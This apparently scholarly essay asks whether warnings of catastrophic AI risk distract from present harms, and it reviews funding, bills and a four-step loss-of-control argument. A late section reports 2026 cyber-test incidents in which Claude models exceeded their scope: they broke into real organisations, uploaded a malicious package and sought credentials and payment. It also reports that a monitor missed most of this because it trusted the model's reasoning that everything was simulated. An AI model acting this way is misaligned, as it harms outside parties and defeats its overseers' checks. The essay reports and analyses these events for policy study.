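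In another example, Bareis and colleagues write that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy through their ties to Vice President JD Vance. This is odd, because Bareis and colleagues themselves call Andreessen an accelerationist, meaning someone who wants technology to develop faster.

Catastrophic risk now has a prominent place in the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from late 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest on releases, since a company would need approval before releasing such a model. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

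None of these bills has become law, and Congress has been slow with AI bills generally. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor. One of the eleven would have required audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI, so concern about such systems had not put it ahead of the others.

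Groups that warn of AI catastrophe and groups that work on present harms also overlap more in their campaigning than the distraction claim would suggest. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for binding safety standards and independent audits of advanced AI, citing that summer's AI incidents. The signatories include the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, both known for warnings about extinction, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. A sceptic could still point out that the letter treats standards for advanced AI as the minimum and mentions the safety of children who use chatbots only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

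### Money and expertise

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes the most detailed case about resources. This position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, accepts that long-term risks are serious but rejects superintelligence as the sole focus. It criticises effective altruism, which tries to do good on the basis of evidence and calculation, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future.

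Loi and colleagues object mainly to the way longtermists often compare options by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. Then an action that lowers its probability by one in a million has an expected value of a million lives, which exceeds the expected value of almost any measure against discrimination. Loi and colleagues argue that someone who reasons like this will always put present harms second, however serious they are. They also object that such probabilities are personal judgements, not observed frequencies, and that human rights cannot be included in such a calculation.

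Loi and colleagues make a more careful version of the distraction claim, because they specify when to expect distraction. They allow that work on the near and the distant future could in theory help each other, but they think this stops being true when funders treat existential risk as categorically more important. Their objection does not apply to a funder who worries about AI catastrophe because it might happen within their own lifetime, since that reasoning does not depend on the trillion future lives.

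They give some evidence of where the money went. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI has offered grants for research on superhuman systems since 2023, and a British-led project with public and private backers funds similar work. On political influence, they report that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy.

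The $336 million is a large sum, but the paper gives no comparable figure for accountability work and does not show that the foundation would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software. A donor who cares mainly about extinction might have spent the money on pandemics instead. The fellowship is evidence of access to a senator's office, but it doesn't show that Heinrich dropped a present-day problem because of it. On the other side, Swoboda and colleagues note, again from Grunewald's post, that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding, but those organisations might have grown faster without the competition.

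Bareis and colleagues defend the claim on more general grounds. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so attention given to one possible future must come from another future or from a present problem. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, investment and politics on which AI development depends. If they are right, the literature has a real weakness, but their review does not measure this trade-off or show where attention would otherwise have gone.

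The claim is probably most plausible for expertise, because a researcher who spends a year on one problem cannot spend that year on another. A study could trace what people worked on before they moved into AI safety, or compare what the same funders supported before and after 2023, but neither paper does this.

### What the argument has to assume

Swoboda and colleagues set the distraction argument out in premises, working from newspaper articles, blog posts and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

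- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debate on AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

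Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives do have a loud voice in AI policy, but so did the tobacco and energy industries, which used theirs to play risks down. A company trying to steer the discussion toward weaker rules would be taking a strange risk by telling legislators that its product might kill everyone.

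The argument also depends on attention being zero-sum, so that more for one risk means less for another. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one such connection, in which the social and political damage from present AI can make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues suggest a similar one, in which human rights violations erode democracy and leave society unable to deal with existential threats. If so, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk.

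Swoboda and colleagues admit that trade-offs exist. Removing bias from training data may be a priority for someone concerned with discrimination, but it would not help against a system that escapes control. They conclude that some distraction is possible but that the claim as critics usually make it lacks evidence. That seems right, though their own evidence is not strong. It consists mostly of individual cases from 2023 and 2024, and the four effects they examine do not include the diversion of charitable money, which worries AlgorithmWatch. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

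Proof that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms would not show that the risk is unreal, because the argument is about the effects of that talk, not the likelihood of catastrophe. A town council that spends all its meetings on a cracked dam may well neglect its roads, but the state of the roads doesn't show whether the dam will hold. It also doesn't show that the council has its priorities wrong, since that depends on how dangerous the dam is.

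## Does her argument answer the case for catastrophic AI risk?

Hermann comes closest to addressing this case in her June 2024 essay, although its main subject is AI in universities. She mentions warnings from Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. She also quotes the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, whose signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. The signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of today's AI. Hermann has no doubt that AI demands global attention, but she calls it "a subject of debate" whether such statements are more than a marketing ploy and a distraction from privacy, copyright and labour conditions.

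She then reads the warnings much as she reads films. For her, Skynet stands for oppressive systems in which nobody can object, and AI has become the obvious image for them. A 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaced Aldous Huxley's human world government with an AI called Indra, and she is quite sure that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial* would turn the court into an inscrutable AI. She argues that real warnings, read the same way, express unease that science has slipped out of human control and now serves power and profit. She therefore advises universities to use AI to find unfair practices, such as giving lower marks to good essays written in plain language, and not simply to speed those practices up.

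This kind of reading works better for films than for the statement. A director who invents Skynet is not asserting that it will exist, so a critic is free to say what it stands for. Hinton was making an assertion, which may also reveal something about the state of science, but that doesn't establish whether it is true. People who fear catastrophe argue that companies and states will keep building dangerous systems to avoid falling behind, so her metaphor is also closer to the literal warning than she seems to notice.

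Hermann also points out that some of the people who warn against unrestricted AI development are carrying it out themselves. She calls this "criti-hype", a term from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, explains the term differently, as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype around the technology it attacks. Its example is US senator Jeff Merkley's worry that emotion recognition would let governments pick out dissidents with great accuracy. Such a warning repeats the sellers' claim that the software can read emotions. It might also lead to a ban on using the software at protests that leaves employers free to use it on job applicants.

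Hermann's version of the criti-hype charge describes Altman fairly well, but in it Hermann accuses him of inconsistency, and an inconsistent person can still be right. In Vinsel's sense, an extinction warning is criti-hype only if AI cannot become as powerful as the warning assumes. Calling a warning criti-hype in that sense therefore assumes that AI cannot become that powerful, which is the point in dispute.

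The suspicion that companies talk about future dangers to draw attention from present ones also fits some signatories much better than others. Heil and von Wendt discuss it in their 2024 interview. Von Wendt understands why people distrust Musk and Altman, who are doing all they can to bring the danger about. But he notes that more than 200 well-known scientists signed the 2023 statement, and he finds it arrogant of the German columnist Sascha Lobo to call such people "useful idiots". He would rather discuss their arguments than their motives.

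### The case in four steps

The 2023 statement is a single sentence and contains no argument, so the reasoning has to come from elsewhere. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, review several versions of it, including one by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Put together, they run roughly like this:

1. Companies build AI systems that can plan, act on their own and do many kinds of work extremely well. Dung thinks systems capable of disempowering humanity are feasible by 2100, and that someone will build them because no company or state can count on the others to hold back.
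2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend. A system in training may learn to exploit flaws in the way developers score it, or learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training.
3. Power is useful for almost any goal. A system cannot finish its task after someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with extra money, computers or access. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
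4. Oversight fails. A system that recognises a test may behave well only during tests, and one that can copy itself to other machines is hard to shut down.

If all four hold, people could permanently lose control of a system that works against them.

The case for catastrophic risk doesn't require AI to have consciousness, malice or a humanlike body. Software can plan without feeling anything, and a badly designed score is enough to give it an unintended goal. A system can also resist being switched off without fearing death. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that, for most goals an agent that learns from rewards could have, the best strategy is to keep many options open, which being switched off would prevent. The proof doesn't assume any psychology, though it is about ideal agents, which real training may not produce. A system doesn't need a body because it can persuade people or break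 into computers over a network.

In her 2021 paper, Hermann treats a machine with a will of its own as the wrong thing to fear. That is a reasonable reply to *Terminator*, but it doesn't answer the four steps, which need only a system that selects actions by how well they serve some goal, whether or not that counts as a will.

Von Wendt, who wrote his doctorate on AI in 1988, explains the second step by comparing it to having a house built. He says anyone who has done this knows how hard it is to get a contractor to do exactly what they want. The client may explain the job badly, the contractor may want to do as little as possible for the money, and defects may appear only years later. He expects these problems to be worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court.

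He goes too far, though, when he says conflict with humans is almost inevitable once an AI can make complex plans that include itself. Whether a system resists correction depends on how its developers trained it, and they may succeed in training it to accept limits.

The experimental evidence is much less settled than the argument. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that a dangerous system might have, such as self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered it fully and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. The team concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence is weak, not that the probability is low.

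Strategic deception had the broadest support, from seven assessments, but some of the apparent deception may have been pattern matching in response to artificial prompts. The evidence on self-copying was mixed. No study did well on whether its results would apply in the real world. Uuk and Koivula both work for the Future of Life Institute, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

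The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its judgement that the evidence leans slightly against AI systems understanding their own situation already looks dated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

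### Does it matter if the fear began in fiction?

Hermann writes only that the warnings echo themes from science fiction. Heffernan, who cites her as another critic of literal readings, goes further and claims that the fear of superintelligence comes from fiction, not science. Heffernan starts with Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Butler's 1872 novel is a satire whose characters destroy every machine of the previous 271 years, after arguing for several years about whether a laundry mangle is dangerous. Butler himself called the novel's comparison of machines with evolving species a misuse of analogy, so in Heffernan's view Turing took a joke literally. In the 1960s Turing's wartime colleague Irving John Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine",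 also recommended taking science fiction seriously now and then.

Heffernan adds a psychological explanation. She thinks that people who sincerely believe in a murderous AI cannot admit their industry's responsibility for damage to society and the climate, and are displacing it.

This is good intellectual history, but an idea can begin in a novel and still be true. Mobile phones work even though Martin Cooper got his objective from *Star Trek*. In the passage Heffernan quotes, Turing also gives reasons, which are that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Those reasons may be poor, but whether they are doesn't depend on anything Butler wrote. Good also raised the problem of control, since he thought the machine would be humanity's last necessary invention only if it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

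The origin of the fear does affect how much weight testimony deserves. Someone who believes in the danger only because Hinton and Altman do should become less confident on learning that such people got the idea from stories. That weakens the 2023 statement as evidence, but not the four steps, which anyone can check without trusting the signatories. The psychological explanation has the same limit, and people could just as easily say that critics dismiss the danger because they would rather not be afraid.

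The artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) makes a wider critique in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He quotes Hermann's 2021 account of science fiction and agrees with her that the genre can offer metaphors but not valid forecasts. Unlike her, he addresses the arguments for catastrophic risk directly. He accepts that AI systems could become hard to control even if they have no "intrinsic will to power", and finds it plausible that engineers will entrust critical tasks to powerful systems without adequate controls.

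Grba objects that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible without explaining how it would come about. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's 2014 book, but the four steps do not need an AI that surpasses people at everything. Von Wendt, for example, imagines one that is skilled at planning and manipulation but cannot fry an egg. Grba also sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. That does not count against instrumental convergence, in which the software seeks power as a means to the goal it already has.

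Some of the people who worry most about AI share Hermann's dislike of robot stories. Von Wendt published a novel, *Virtua*, about an AI that manipulates people and escapes control, yet he says it is meant mainly to entertain and does not predict the future. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, complains in an interview with Hilden in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She says real AI systems have "no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever". That description fits Hermann's view, but Javorsky still thinks the risk is serious.

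### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into real organisations' computers during safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was the first account of the cases involving Claude, the company's family of models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

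In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case, from January:

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the test | Stopped once it concluded that they were real |
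| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

The Mythos 5 case is the most worrying. To upload its package, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number, and when that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model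 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

This supports the risk case. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the model to attack strangers. It sought money and access as means to a narrow task, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Oversight also failed, since tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. A monitoring system that checks records afterwards would have flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 per cent.

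These cases show that a capable system can do serious harm through recklessness alone. But they are not evidence of a system that schemes to keep power. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything or evade oversight, and the models were carrying out an instruction to attack something.

Hermann's emphasis on people also fits these events well. Someone left the connection open, and nobody told the models which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The company's preference for a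 convenient product therefore helped to produce a reckless model. People overlook such decisions when they talk about AI as an independent force.

However, blaming people can also understate the models' faults, as Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents did. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had decided that the models had disregarded evidence and acted recklessly, and that it had been too sure about what the models believed.

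Two other cases make it hard to blame only the open connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In an incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, its models got out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

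Most of the detail about Claude comes from Anthropic, the company that made it. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate the four cases with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

### Where the two agendas meet and where they compete

The incidents give people who worry about present harms and people who worry about catastrophe the same reason to want disclosure. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July account had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them, and the company was still trying to reach the third. A job applicant rejected by a biased program is in a similar position, because only the employer or the developer can see what happened.

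Liability is another shared interest. Von Wendt's point that nobody can sue an AI raises Hermann's question of who is responsible for it. A rule that made companies pay for the damage their systems cause could help both the rejected applicant and the hacked firm. It would also give companies a reason to hesitate before trading safety for convenience. Hermann has not proposed such a rule, but it would fit her general call for regulation.

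Uuk and colleagues recommend incident reporting and independent testing, and note that tests of an AI's power to persuade would also help against deliberate misuse. Those tests should appeal to Hermann, who fears software that manipulates people for someone else's benefit. But outside testing has its own risks, since an outside firm built the environment in Anthropic's four cases and a government institute ran the British tests.

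The two agendas even share a concern about one kind of catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control to AI as a form of loss of control, alongside AI systems actively undermining human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. An example would be an authority that relies on software it can no longer explain or overrule, which looks a lot like Hermann's modern version of Kafka's court.

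Present-day harms and catastrophic risks compete most obviously for attention. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, partly because other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel, assess the broader concerns. An influential report therefore dropped privacy and copyright, two of the three issues Hermann named in 2024, though the panel may make up for it. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence, but they also want regulators to accept weaker evidence for loss of control than for simpler risks. An agency with a small staff would struggle to do both.

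The two problems can also need different remedies. Von Wendt would stop developing general AI until people know how to control it, and would put the money into specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That might well reduce the risk of catastrophe. But the predictive policing and recruiting software that Hermann criticises are specialised systems too, so his pause would not apply to them.

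A deeper conflict concerns who should be in control. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Grba complains that talk of aligning AI with human interests assumes that those interests do not conflict. An AI that always obeyed its developer would count as a success under Uuk and colleagues' definition, but it would worsen the harms that worry Hermann if the developer wanted to spy on or manipulate people.
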